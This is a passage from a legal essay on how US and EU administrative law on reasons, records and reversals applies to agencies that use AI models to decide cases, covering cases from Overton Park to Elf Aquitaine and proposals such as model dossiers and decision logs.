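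Plausibility is a poor test of a language model's reasons, because the model writes plausible text whether or not anyone has done the analysis. Coglianese asked ChatGPT whether the Environmental Protection Agency should tighten its ozone limit, and it recommended a cut from 70 to 60 parts per billion, with reasons. He argues that the agency could not lawfully rely on this answer alone, and that its officials would still have to review the health evidence and compare other limits, including the present one. In a model that only produces scores, implausible behaviour may be visible only across many cases. *Machine Rulemaking* imagines a benefits model that comes to delay only claimants called Daniel, where each delay would look ordinary on its own.

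### Reasons about the system and reasons about the case

If an agency can't explain a model's individual outputs, it may explain the model instead. It can say why it adopted the model, what data it used for training, how it tested the model and how often the model was wrong. These reasons are about the system and don't explain the result in a particular applicant's case.

*Machine Rulemaking* illustrates the difference with a third invented case. The Social Security Administration (SSA), which has a long backlog of disability claims, trains a model on past claims and officials' decisions on them. The model approves claims it rates very likely to succeed and moves those it rates very unlikely to succeed to the back of the queue. In tests, it was as accurate as officials on both groups.

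Several arguments favour accepting reasons about the system for mass decisions like these. Coglianese argues that an agency can justify using a tool for specific, repeatable tasks by showing that it performs better than people, and that deliberately refusing to use such a tool would almost certainly be arbitrary. In earlier work discussed in *Machine Rulemaking*, Coglianese and David Lehr point out that the law has never required judges to look inside officials' minds. Agencies also decide many cases through general rules and internal guidance without reconsidering the policy each time. The Supreme Court approved something similar in *Baltimore Gas*, where the Commission applied one finding about buried waste to every licence.

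*Machine Rulemaking* accepts that an agency could probably pass arbitrary-and-capricious review in this way, but argues that this would satisfy the test formally without serving its purpose. A carefully built model can still produce irrational results, and can get worse without anyone noticing. Judges can follow a conventional model of a whale population because each variable stands for something real, such as deaths from killer whales. A dispute over which algorithm engineers used to train a network is much harder for them to evaluate. *Machine Rulemaking* also doubts that *Baltimore Gas* deference should extend to the FDA example, since the agency's expertise is in drugs, not machine learning.

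If the SSA model gets 95 per cent of 100,000 claims right, 5,000 people have a wrong result, and nobody can tell from the error rate who they are. If the agency measured accuracy by agreement with past decisions, it also counted the model as correct when it repeated an official's mistake. A one-off choice has no error rate at all. The EPA, for example, essentially sets one national standard per pollutant, as Coglianese notes.

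*Baltimore Gas* suggests when an agency can give reasons for the system as a whole instead of for each decision. The Commission could decide the waste question once because every power station would send its waste to a common repository, so the answer did not depend on the station. The boards still had to consider health and social effects in each licensing case. By analogy, reasons about the system are enough for questions that have the same answer in every case, such as whether the agency should sort claims by likelihood of success. They can't show that the model read a particular claimant's medical evidence correctly. *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the welfare case, supports the same distinction.

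A successor at the SSA who has only the reasons about the system can decide whether to keep the model, retrain it or switch it off. If the agency broke the error rates down by type of claim, she knows where to look for mistakes first. She needs recent figures, though. *Machine Rulemaking* proposes that agencies publish yearly reports on their models' error rates, decisions and odd results. But if she switches the model off, she inherits a queue of delayed claims with no stated reason for any of them, and must assess each one from the beginning. She also can't teach new staff to decide as the model did, because nobody wrote down the rule it followed.

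If she had only the reasons for each case, she could review and correct individual claims and use them as examples to train staff. She might never notice the pattern with the Daniels, because it appears only when somebody counts. She also wouldn't know how often the model's reasons had accompanied a wrong result.

The expense of writing a paragraph for every claim used to be a fair excuse for not doing it. A language model can now draft one cheaply, but the paragraph is worth having only if it is true. The agency could also have experienced officials decide a random sample of claims every month, with full reasons and without seeing the model's answer. Their decisions would keep the estimate of the error rate up to date and give the successor worked cases that don't depend on the model.

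## The administrative record and what it leaves out

To check an agency's reasons against the evidence, a successor needs the papers the agency had in front of it. American judges need the same papers, and they have worked out which ones count, who collects them and when no more can be added. The two leading cases concern a highway through a park in Memphis and a proposed bank in Hartsville, South Carolina.

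### The papers in front of the official

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), residents and conservation groups tried to stop a six-lane interstate highway from being built through a 342-acre park. The road would have destroyed 26 acres and cut the zoo off from the rest of the park. Under statutes of 1966 and 1968, the Secretary of Transportation could not approve federal money for a road through a public park if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. If there was none, the plans still had to do everything possible to limit the harm. One Secretary agreed to the route in April 1968, and his successor, John Volpe, gave final approval in November 1969. Neither explained why the road could not go around the park or why the design could not be changed to reduce the damage.

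When the residents sued, the government defended the decision with affidavits (sworn written statements) prepared for the lawsuit. Two lower courts accepted them. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected them as post hoc rationalisations. He also pointed out that the APA requires judges to review the "whole record" and that a few affidavits were not the whole record. The department had its own file on the highway, but the lower courts had not used it. Marshall sent the case back so that the trial judge could review the "full administrative record that was before the Secretary at the time".

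The agency compiles the administrative record, which holds such things as studies, correspondence and objections, including papers that count against the decision. The record closes when the agency decides, so neither side can normally use a study that arrives a month later. The judge then reads the record to see whether the agency kept within its powers, considered the relevant factors and avoided a clear error of judgement.

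Marshall expected that the file alone might not show which factors the Secretary had weighed. If it didn't, the trial judge could call the officials to testify, or the Secretary could write out his findings. The judge should read those findings critically because they would be written after the decision.

Justice Harry Blackmun explained in a short separate opinion why the file contained so little. Federal officials had first approved the route in 1956, and since then several offices had handled it and Congress had changed the legal test. Volpe was defending a route for which his predecessor had given no reasons.

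In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed an agency decision that came with only a very short explanation. In 1967 a group applied to open a national bank in Hartsville. The Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who licenses national banks, refused in a brief letter. After a second field examination he refused again, writing that he could not reach "a favorable conclusion as to the need factor" and listing the deposits of five local institutions. The appeals court found that he had twice failed to explain himself clearly, and it ordered a trial at which both sides would present evidence afresh and the judge would make his own findings.

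The Supreme Court cancelled that order in an unsigned opinion. It held that judges must work from the record "already in existence, not some new record" made in court. If the explanation was inadequate, the judge could ask the Comptroller to expand it. But he had given a reason at the time, that Hartsville did not need another bank, and the court had to judge his decision by that reason. If the record did not support it, the court had to set the decision aside and return the application to him.

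### Why drafts and doubts stay out

Agencies normally leave drafts, staff recommendations and internal arguments out of the record. American courts generally accept this but differ on details such as whether the agency must list what it has withheld.

One justification for leaving internal memos out of the record follows from *Chenery*, since a memo from an engineer who preferred a northern route shows what one employee thought, not why the agency acted. Marshall wrote in *Overton Park* that judges should usually avoid inquiring into officials' "mental processes". He cited *United States v. Morgan* (1941), in which the Court disapproved of lawyers questioning the Secretary of Agriculture about how he studied a case on stockyard charges. If the agency made findings when it decided, a challenger needs strong evidence of bad faith before a judge will allow such questions.

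The other justification is candour. The deliberative process privilege lets an agency withhold papers in which officials discussed a decision before making it, because officials may stop writing down their doubts if they expect an opponent to read them out in court. This is hard to test because nobody can count memos that were never written.

Both arguments make sense for a court, but they exclude papers that a successor would often read first. If a new application arrives from Hartsville in 1975, a later Comptroller can look up the old deposit figures, about $40 million. But she can't tell from the letter how close the decision was, whether the two examiners agreed, or how much more business the town would have needed to support another bank. If anyone wrote that down, it was probably in a draft. In Memphis, the government argued in court that a tunnel would cost far more, create safety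 hazards and increase air pollution. An engineer reopening the question would want the estimates behind those claims and any design that nearly worked.

The privilege doesn't stop her from reading these papers, because it protects the agency against outsiders and she works there. But nobody has a reason to collect them. Staff preparing a file for litigation will look after the papers a judge will see and leave the rest in the email accounts of people who later retire.

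Official advice on records has mostly concerned access. In February 2026, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, published a notice titled *Adoption of Recommendations*. One recommendation covers records in adjudication, meaning decisions on individual cases such as benefits and licences. It advises agencies to make relevant records easy for their own officials to obtain, preferably in electronic form, and not to make applicants fetch papers the agency already holds. It also advises them to consider whether another agency's data are accurate, complete, timely and relevant before using them to decide who qualifies for a benefit, and to let parties to a hearing inspect material that is not privileged.

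A successor would benefit from this, since she is one of the officials who should have access to the files. An agency that feeds another department's data into a model would also benefit from running the check on accuracy and relevance. However, the recommendation applies only to records that already exist. It does not cover what officials should write down, and it does not mention AI.

### Prompts and outputs as official records

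The Federal Records Act affects whether a draft survives more than the APA does. It requires agencies to keep "adequate and proper documentation" of their decisions, among other things. The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) oversees this duty, and in August 2026 it issued *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which covers inputs, outputs, data, audit trails and software.

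Under National Archives (NARA) guidance, using an AI platform does not "in and of itself" create a federal record, according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026). Whether the material is a record depends on how officials create, maintain and use it. FedScoop adds that officials need not keep what they generate for "personal convenience". According to Qflow's *NARA says AI use doesn't automatically create federal records*, a vendor's summary, a prompt becomes a record when the agency saves it in an official system and staff circulate it or use it for official purposes. An output becomes one when the agency saves it there and uses it for official business. Search results that the agency never acts on are not records. The agency may destroy a record only under a schedule that NARA has approved.

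An AI decision-maker's final output should easily pass this test if the agency saves it, but the rejected outputs probably won't. An official who asks a chatbot the same question five times and copies the answer she likes best may leave a record of only that answer. The other four would be lost, much as rejected drafts are left out of the administrative record, although a successor would learn a good deal from them.

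Earlier guidance from the U.S. Army (2025) is stricter. It makes AI system owners responsible for capturing the records their systems generate, and covers all user interactions, including prompts and generated content. A successor would be better off under the Army's approach but would have far more to read.

Prompts might also reach the administrative record through the APA. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, note that courts already require an agency to explain the assumptions and methods behind any mathematical model it uses to make a rule. They infer that an agency relying on a language model must explain how it chose the model, how it prompted it, how it checked the results and why it trusts them. Their analysis, which they call provisional, is about officials who simply approve what a model has drafted. If courts agree, agencies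 will have to keep their prompts so that they can defend them.

An agency might reply that a model's intermediate reasoning is deliberation and so belongs outside the record. One reason to leave deliberation out is that officials write more candidly when they don't expect a judge to read it. That reason is weak for a model, which won't write more guardedly in the next case because a judge read its reasoning in this one. It is stronger for prompts, where an official may reveal what she thinks of the applicant. But it only affects what outsiders can see, and the agency can still save both the prompts and the reasoning for its future officials.

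### Records from commissioning to investigation

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes keeping records long before and after a decision. It starts from English administrative law, which has no general duty to give reasons. Judges look at the process, for example whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. The paper argues that a reviewer can ask the same about an automated system without understanding the model, by looking at the factors the designers selected, the training data, and the inputs and outputs in each case.

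They divide the process into four stages:

- **Commissioning.** The organisation keeps its reasons for wanting the system, its assessments of the risks, its contracts, and papers such as the minutes of meetings where managers discussed the plan.
- **Model building.** Developers record where the data came from, how they cleaned it, which methods they tried and dropped, and how they defined success when they tested the model.
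- **Decision-making.** The organisation logs the inputs, outputs, times and software versions, what the staff saw and what they did. It also records how it communicated the decision and what it did to carry it out.
- **Investigation.** The organisation keeps the results of audits, the changes it made because of them, and a note of what it disclosed to whom.

Cobbe and colleagues want the record to include the options that people dismissed, which a court's record leaves out. They also extend the record past the point where the administrative record closes. A successor who wants to reverse a decision has to know what followed from it, such as a loan that the bank has already paid out. They also insist on recording what actually happens. A manual may require a caseworker to check every refusal, but only a log of what she opened and changed can show whether she did.

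They don't want organisations to keep everything, because that would take enormous storage and expose personal information that the police or a surveillance programme might want, and a reviewer could lose the important papers among the rest. They suggest choosing records by asking who is likely to demand an account, and they list elected representatives, courts, auditors and regulators, professional peers, and the public. Successors aren't on the list, although professional peers come close. An agency that uses this method should add successors, or it may discard records that only they would want.

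### What a successor would learn from Caputo's dossier

Caputo's Model and System Dossier would put similar material into the administrative record itself. An agency would prepare a dossier whenever it adopted a new AI system for making rules or deciding cases, with more detail when the stakes were higher. Challengers could then attack a decision by pointing to gaps in the dossier. Caputo also makes proposals on model updates and on how far judges should trust an audited system.

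Caputo doubts that courts should ask agencies to translate a model's output into conventional reasons, because this invites post hoc rationalisation. Most of the dossier's nine elements therefore concern the system as a whole.

| Element of the dossier | What a successor learns about the system | What she learns about one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, scope and decision role | What the system does, and whether staff review all, some or none of its outputs | Whether a person should have looked at the case, but not whether anyone did |
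| Data provenance | What data the developers trained it on, what it processes, and known gaps | What kind of information it normally uses, but not what it received in this case |
| Performance evaluation | Error rates, including differences between groups and types of case | How often similar cases went wrong |
| Stress testing and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) | Known weaknesses, and why the agency used the system despite them | Which faults to look for in the file |
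| Monitoring plan | How the agency would notice declining accuracy, and what it would do | Nothing, unless the agency also keeps dated results |
| Explainability and traceability | Which kinds of explanation the system can produce, and their limits | The factors, citations or written rationale for the case, if the agency saved them |
| Change log | What the agency changed, when and why | Which version made the decision, if the case file has a date |
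| Governance and accountability | Who owned the system and could authorise changes | Whom to ask, if they still work there |
| Procurement and vendor constraints | The agency's rights to audit the system, obtain data and move to another supplier | Whether she can still get the vendor's logs for the case |

Caputo would have agencies document whether reviewers actually use their discretion. If reviewers almost never overrule the system, a successor can tell from this record that it was an AI decision-maker in practice, whatever its official description.

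Only the explainability element deals directly with individual cases, and Caputo leaves unclear whether the agency must keep an explanation for every decision or only describe the kinds of explanation available. Because a language model's rationale may rely on evidence that is not in the file, he wants rationales to cite specific documents that someone can check.

The dossier takes little work for what it provides, since an agency can write one document for a system that decides a million claims. But it works best alongside dated case files that name the model version. If a successor finds in the change log that a faulty update was live from 3 March to 20 April, she can use the case files to find and reopen every refusal made between those dates.

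### What the vendor keeps

Agencies buy many of their AI systems from private companies, which may refuse to disclose how the systems work. Cobbe and colleagues mention an applicant in Australia who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and its details were protected intellectual property.

In *FAR from the APA* (2026), a post on the administrative-law blog Notice & Comment, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform blame federal purchasing rules for gaps in the administrative record. US agencies buy most AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which is meant for ordinary commercial products. Part 12 is fast because the government buys on roughly the same terms as other customers. A vendor that doesn't give other customers its training data, model weights (the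 numbers that determine the model's behaviour) or audit logs doesn't have to give them to the government either. The government can ask for more, but the vendor can refuse. Goodwin and Salem conclude that an agency generally can't buy a model this way, use it to write rules and still comply with the Administrative Procedure Act (APA).

Their main example is SweetREX, a tool running mainly on Google's Gemini, which the Department of Government Efficiency used to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations. Staff who disagreed with the tool had to explain why in writing. A successor would therefore find human reasons where staff overruled the model, but possibly none where they accepted its output. Another Notice & Comment post, on government contract awards, warns that time pressure can also leave a record of conclusions without the analysis behind them.

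Goodwin and Salem want agencies to buy AI for such decisions under Part 15 of the same regulation, which lets them negotiate individual terms on training data and audits. They accept that this would be slower. They think memos from the White House budget office can't fix the problem, because the memos don't bind vendors until an agency writes them into a contract. They are also sceptical of adding special clauses to Part 12 purchases, and the industry protested when the government's purchasing agency proposed one in March 2026. The government plans to revise the whole regulation in a series of twelve proposed rules, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's alert.

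Goodwin and Salem probably overstate the conflict with the APA. If an agency uses a model to find outdated rules, but its own staff examine each rule and write the reasons, the agency can defend the result without the training data. The data would be of little help anyway, because a reviewer who learned that a model had trained on prejudiced forum posts would still not know whether the posts had affected a particular decision.

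A successor needs the agency's prompts, the documents it supplied and the answers it received more than the training data, and the agency can save all of these without the vendor's secrets. The agency is at greater risk when the system runs on the vendor's servers and the only complete log is there, or when the vendor withdraws the model. Secrecy most weakens the dossier's elements on data and testing, and Caputo would require the agency to explain what it could not obtain and why.

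He suggests that judges could order vendors to disclose details confidentially to the court and the challengers' experts. He adds that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not make decisions affecting people's rights. But a disclosure order helps only people already in a lawsuit. A successor needs the same access under the contract, including a right to the logs after the agency stops paying for the system.

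## The duty to state reasons in European Union law

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has applied the treaties' duty to state reasons in cases as different as customs bills and frozen bank accounts. More recently, courts in several member states have had to rule on what similar national duties require when an algorithm makes the decision.

### Who has to give reasons

Under Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, legal acts "shall state the reasons on which they are based". The duty covers legislation, including the regulations and directives that apply across the Union, as well as decisions about one person or company. EU lawmakers begin each law with numbered recitals explaining it, whereas the US Congress can pass a statute without explanation. The APA requires little in writing, and judges developed most of the American duty to give reasons.

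Mendes, a legal scholar, traces the European duty to the Coal and Steel Community, which six countries founded by a 1951 treaty. She describes its purposes much as judges elsewhere do: to inform governments and citizens, support judicial review and make decision-makers regulate themselves.

Article 41(2)(c) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights repeats the duty as part of a right to good administration. As Fink and Gentile (2023) explain in *Article 41*, the article binds only the EU's own institutions, bodies, offices and agencies. The Court has occasionally seemed to read it more widely, but usually holds that it does not bind member states. When national authorities act within the scope of EU law, a separate general principle of EU law with much the same content applies to them. A national tax office applying purely national rules is subject only to its own country's law.

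English law has no general duty to give reasons, but statutes require them for particular decisions, and judges sometimes require them as a matter of fairness.

### The Commission and its experts

The leading case on reasons and discretion is the Court of Justice's *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), in which a Munich university disputed the customs duty on an electron microscope it had imported from Japan. Scientific instruments entered duty-free unless a European manufacturer made one of equivalent scientific value. The customs office first let the microscope in duty-free, then demanded DM 31,110. It referred the dispute to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which decided in 1983 that a Philips model was equivalent.

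The German court hearing the case pointed out that the Court of Justice had always intervened in such technical decisions only for a manifest error or a misuse of power. The Court of Justice left the Commission its discretion, but held that discretion makes procedural safeguards more important, because without them judges cannot check whether the facts and the law justified its use. The Commission had to examine the case carefully and impartially, hear the university and give adequate reasons, and it had done none of these.

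The Commission had consulted a group of experts and admitted that it always followed their opinions because it had no other information about the instruments. Nothing showed that the experts knew enough about chemistry, biology or the earth sciences, the fields in which the university used the microscope, or had asked anyone who did. The university knew best what it needed the instrument for, but the procedure gave it no chance to address the experts. The Commission's stated reasons merely repeated the wording of a 1981 decision without explaining why the Philips model could do the same scientific work.

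An agency that adopts a model's output because it has no other source of information is in much the same position as the Commission. The Court did not object to relying on experts, but it asked whether they were competent in the field and had the facts that only the applicant could supply. An agency could answer the same questions about a model by recording the kinds of case it tested the model on and what the applicant submitted. If the record shows that the agency tested the model only on claims for back injuries, a successor will know to distrust its decisions on psychiatric claims.

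Copied reasons are much easier to produce now than in 1983. A successor who finds the same paragraph in a thousand refusals can't tell whether the system considered each applicant's individual circumstances.

### How much an authority must say

The usual statement of the standard comes from the Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Chambre syndicale nationale* (1998), which lawyers call *Sytraval*. In 1987 the French post office transferred its cash transport to a new company, Sécuripost, which it controlled almost entirely. The post office seconded more than 220 officials to Sécuripost, which also received two loans from its parent. Competitors complained to the Commission in 1989 that this was illegal state aid. The Commission rejected the complaint in 1992, withdrew that decision when the competitors sued, and rejected the complaint again at the end of 1993.

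The Court held that a statement of reasons must show the institution's reasoning clearly and unequivocally, so that the people concerned can understand the decision and judges can review it. What the statement must contain depends on the decision, the kind of reasons given and people's interest in an explanation. The Commission had to explain why the facts and legal points in the complaint did not show that there was state aid. It did not have to address points that were plainly irrelevant or minor, or objections that the competitors might have raised if they had seen its file.

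The Court also judges the reasons in their context, including the legal rules on the subject. This makes sense for the recipient of a decision, who has usually exchanged letters with the authority and knows what the dispute is about. A successor reading the decision ten years later doesn't have that background, so a refusal that adequately answers a complaint may mean little to her unless the authority has kept the complaint with it.

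*Sytraval* also separates inadequate reasons from wrong ones. Missing or inadequate reasons breach an essential procedural requirement, and judges must raise the breach even if no party has. If the reasons are clear but mistaken, the error is one of substance, and judges consider it only if the applicant raises it. The lower court had confused the two. It criticised the Commission's reasons because the Commission had not compared Sécuripost's rents with those competitors paid, but that was a criticism of the investigation. The Court still upheld the annulment of the decision, on narrower grounds.

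European judges still separate the adequacy of a decision's reasons from its substantive legality. In *Neos* (2025), the Court of Justice recounted that the General Court below it had found the Commission's reasons on a minimum pay condition for state aid defective, while noting that this did not concern the decision's substantive legality. American arbitrary-and-capricious review combines the two questions, since the defects listed in *State Farm* include both a missing explanation and one that runs counter to the evidence.

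EU law treats the duty to state reasons separately from the question of whether those reasons are correct. This helps a successor, who can find a mistake in complete but wrong reasons, correct it and see whether the outcome changes, instead of redoing the analysis as she would if the reasons were missing. It also means that an authority can comply with Article 296 and still be wrong. Similarly, an AI system that clearly explains a bad decision has satisfied the duty to state reasons, and somebody else has to catch the error.

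### Reasons first given in court

The European counterpart of *Chenery* is the Court of Justice's *Elf Aquitaine SA v European Commission* (2011). In 2005 the Commission fined several companies, including Elf Aquitaine's subsidiary Arkema, for fixing the market in monochloroacetic acid, an industrial chemical. It held Elf Aquitaine and Arkema jointly liable for €45 million, relying on a presumption that a parent that owns all or nearly all of a subsidiary's shares controls what the subsidiary does. Elf Aquitaine, which held 98 per cent of Arkema's shares, could rebut the presumption by showing that Arkema had acted independently.

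Elf Aquitaine tried to rebut the presumption. The Commission replied that the company's arguments were "assertions" and that documents giving general information about the company were not enough. The General Court found this answer short but understandable. The Court of Justice disagreed, describing the Commission's reasoning as a repetitive series of "bald assertions and denials". The Commission had to explain why the company's evidence was insufficient, because otherwise nobody could rebut the presumption. According to *Pressemitteilung Nr. 101/11* (2011), a German-language press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the judges annulled the decision insofar as it held Elf Aquitaine liable for Arkema's part in the cartel, but rejected Arkema's appeal.

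The Court also held that an authority must normally give the person concerned its reasons at the same time as the decision, and cannot make up for missing reasons by supplying them in court. The rule resembles the one in *Chenery*, but Frankfurter was protecting a policy choice that Congress had left to the agency, while the Court of Justice wanted the person to know, before suing, whether the decision might contain an error.

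Under *Elf Aquitaine*, an authority can still summarise its reasons, or even just refer to earlier decisions, when a decision follows a well-established line. It must give a fuller account when it goes appreciably further than before. Mondaq's *The Court of Justice of the EU reminds the Commission* describes how the Commission lost on similar grounds over a Dutch beer cartel, after treating the parent company and the Grolsch group as one without mentioning any links between the parent and its subsidiary.

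The Court of Justice is still enforcing the rule. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, refused to promote a member of its temporary staff without telling him how his merits compared with those of his colleagues. The General Court thought he "could have inferred" from an internal committee's opinion that his merits were the problem, and accepted the Board's explanations during the case as completing the reasons. The Court of Justice rejected this reasoning, according to *Staff Matters 36* (2026), a newsletter from the staff union Union Syndicale.

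Both cases are relevant to scoring systems. Suppose a benefits agency treats a high fraud score as proof of fraud unless the claimant shows otherwise, and a claimant sends in bank statements. On the reasoning in *Elf Aquitaine*, the agency could not just reply that the statements "do not alter the assessment". It would have to explain why. After the Single Resolution Board's case, it also could not expect to be excused because the claimant might have guessed the reason from its published criteria. A successor at the agency shouldn't have to guess either, since a file will often support several plausible reasons, and she might apply the wrong one to the next claimant.

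### When some of the reasons fail

Authorities often give several reasons for a decision, and some may turn out to be unfounded. The Court of Justice dealt with this in *Commission and Others v Kadi* (2013), known as *Kadi II*. The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a UN Security Council committee had listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. After he won a first case, the Commission kept him on its list in 2008, relying on the committee's short summary of reasons.

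The Court held that judges must check whether the alleged facts have a solid basis, not just whether the reasons sound convincing. If the person disputes a reason, the authority must show that it is well founded. The freeze could stand on a single reason if that reason was specific, supported by evidence and sufficient on its own. None of the reasons for listing Kadi met this standard. The committee alleged, for example, that his firms in Albania had channelled money to extremists, but did not name the firms or the extremists or give any dates. Other allegations were specific enough, but the authorities had no evidence to rebut his detailed denials.

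The Court tied its rule about a single reason to the preventive purpose of such sanctions, so it may not apply to every kind of decision. Where it does apply, an agency that expects a lawsuit has an incentive to include as many grounds as possible in the hope that one survives, and a language model can list eight grounds for a refusal almost as easily as one. A successor who later finds that three of the eight were false needs to know whether the others were enough. The agency should therefore record at the time which grounds it considered sufficient on their own, as Kirstjen Nielsen did in her DACA memorandum.

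### European courts and algorithms

In June 2018 the French Constitutional Council, which checks statutes against the constitution, approved a law that allowed public bodies to make more individual decisions by algorithm alone. It did so because of the law's safeguards. A public body must tell people when it has used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main features on request. People can appeal within the administration, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. A body also may not decide by algorithm alone if a protected secret prevents it from disclosing how the algorithm works.

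The Council added that the responsible body must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. It concluded that an algorithm cannot be the sole basis for an individual decision if it can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval.

This ruling is valuable to a successor, because a system that rewrites its rules may destroy the rule that decided an old case. The ruling does not seem to prohibit machine learning. An agency could train a model, stop it from learning, test it and approve it as a new version. Most large language models do not change between releases, so they would probably satisfy this part of the ruling. The requirement of a detailed explanation would be harder to meet, since an agency can approve a model without knowing how it treated a particular applicant.

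Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled on a simpler kind of system in April 2019. The education ministry had used software to assign teachers to posts after a 2015 recruitment drive, and teachers complained that it had sent them far from home without regard to their preferences and rankings. The judges accepted that software suits large, standardised tasks of this kind. But they treated the algorithm's rules as administrative rules that people had written, which the ministry must be able to explain and judges can review in full. Nobody could understand how the software had assigned the posts, and the judges held that this alone made the procedure unlawful.

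In December 2019 the same court listed three requirements for algorithmic decisions. People must be able to find out that an authority is using an algorithm and understand its logic, a human must be able to check and overrule the result, and the algorithm must not discriminate. Conticelli reports in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, part of a 2026 comparative study in the Italian Journal of Public Law, that the Italian courts treat suppliers' claims to commercial secrecy as secondary. She adds that an authority that cannot easily give access to the source code may provide explanatory notes, which would often be more useful to a successor than the code.

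Sometimes a court must first decide whether an automated response counts as a decision. Conticelli describes an Amsterdam case in which a digital form denied someone Covid support. The authority argued that this was not a formal decision, so the applicant could not object to it, but the district court held that it was a formal decision. If the authority had been right, there would have been no decision to give reasons for, and perhaps no file.

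The Court of Justice's most recent major ruling on automated decisions, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also binds private companies, rather than the duty of public bodies to state reasons. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The agency might satisfy the duty by telling her the extent to which different data would have changed the result. If it claimed trade secrecy, it had to show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the interests on each side.

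The ruling comes from a different branch of law, but it covers something Article 296 leaves open. The Court has not required public bodies to say what would have changed the outcome, which is one of the things a successor most needs to know when deciding the next case.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to an explanation of the role that certain high-risk systems played in decisions about them. It applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but amendments that year postponed the main duties for those systems to 2 December 2027, so its effect before then is uncertain.

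### Whether the human standard is enough

Legal scholars disagree about whether the existing duty is enough for decisions that involve AI. Some, starting from Danish law, argue that these decisions should meet the same standard as human decisions, with no extra requirements. In their example, a municipality refuses to compensate a parent who lost earnings while caring for a sick child, because the child's illness does not count as serious. A proper explanation would cite the statute, describe the illness and show why it is not serious enough, perhaps by comparing it with illnesses that qualify. It would not need to describe the caseworker's brain activity, and these scholars see no more reason to require a model's mathematics. They argue that even a complete account of what caused the output would not help the parent appeal, because it would not connect the output to the law.

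They add that one standard keeps the authority fully responsible, whatever tools it used. To ensure that a system meets this standard, they suggest having an official and a model each draft a decision in the same case. A senior official would then finalise the more convincing draft without knowing whether the official or the model wrote it. Alternatively, the authority could divide its cases at random between human and machine drafters. The final decisions would be added to the model's training data so that its drafts could keep up with changes such as new diagnoses.

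Fink and Gentile describe a traveller whom an AI system has classed as a security risk. If the border officer can't find out which factors led to this, the only reason the officer can give for refusing entry is "because the AI system said so", which does not satisfy Article 41. Fink and Finck's *Reasoned A(I)dministration* (2022) calls the duty to give reasons "a useful starting point" that leaves several matters unclear, and finds that data protection law and the AI Act, then a draft, did not fill the gaps. Lancos, in *Digitalisation of Public Administration in Europe*, also finds the EU's safeguards fragmented and incomplete.

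Officials normally apply a rule to the facts to reach a result. In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, the concluding chapter of the 2026 comparative study, Ferrari Zumbini argues that with machine learning the result comes first, and the authority and the court then work out what could justify it. She finds that legal systems still insist on reasons, but argues that these need not be a written paragraph, as long as the person affected and the court can understand the process. Authorities must also watch the overall pattern of results. In the Dutch child benefits scandal, a system wrongly flagged thousands of people for fraud, and the disproportionate effect on foreigners was visible only in the pattern.

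This describes well what many authorities do, but it is a risky basis for a record. An authority that works backwards from the outcome supplies its reasons after the decision, which *Elf Aquitaine* forbids EU institutions to do. Ferrari Zumbini notes that civil law countries are suspicious of later reasons, and she pairs her approach with a duty to keep logs that let people reconstruct the steps. Without those logs, the authority would only be finding a justification that fits.

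The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. The scholars who defend the human standard have in mind cases that depend on written files and earlier decisions, where an official finalises every draft and can adopt or rewrite a paragraph linking the facts to the law. The border officer in Fink and Gentile's example has only a label. The human standard works as a minimum in both situations, because an authority that can't meet it with a particular system should not let that system decide. It protects people less where officials approve drafts without thinking, because they will then accept a convincing paragraph whether or not the analysis behind it is sound.

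The proposal to keep giving some cases to human drafters might help a successor more than the standard would. If the authority later had to switch the model off, it would still have staff who had been deciding cases from the beginning.

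## How a later decision-maker may continue or reverse a decision

People who take over from a model inherit its past decisions as well as its pending cases, and they must decide which of those decisions to follow in new cases and which to undo. American judges face a similar problem when a new administration reverses the last one's policies, and this is the closest parallel in law to a successor's position.

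### Undoing a rule needs reasons too

In *State Farm*, the case about the cancelled airbag rule, the justices held that an agency must give a reasoned analysis of the change when it cancels an existing rule, though it may not have to explain why it has never regulated something. They rejected the carmakers' argument that judges should treat cancelling a rule like declining to make one, a choice that courts hardly review. The APA supports the justices' view, since agencies must follow the same steps to issue, amend or rescind a rule, as Pierce notes. An agency that adopted a rule presumably thought it served the statute, so when it drops the rule a judge will want to know what has changed.

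Justice Rehnquist agreed that NHTSA owed an explanation, but he thought a change of administration could be part of it. He called such a change "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reconsider the costs and benefits of its programmes, within the limits set by Congress. On this view, new officials may read the same file as their predecessors and weigh it differently. Bell writes in *FCC v. Fox*, an article on a later case, that lawyers largely took *State Farm* to mean that agencies should decide on expertise and factual findings, not politics.

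Rehnquist's point is easier to accept if it applies only to priorities, because an election can change how much a government is willing to spend on preventing road deaths but not how many drivers detach their seat belts.

### The test in the Fox case

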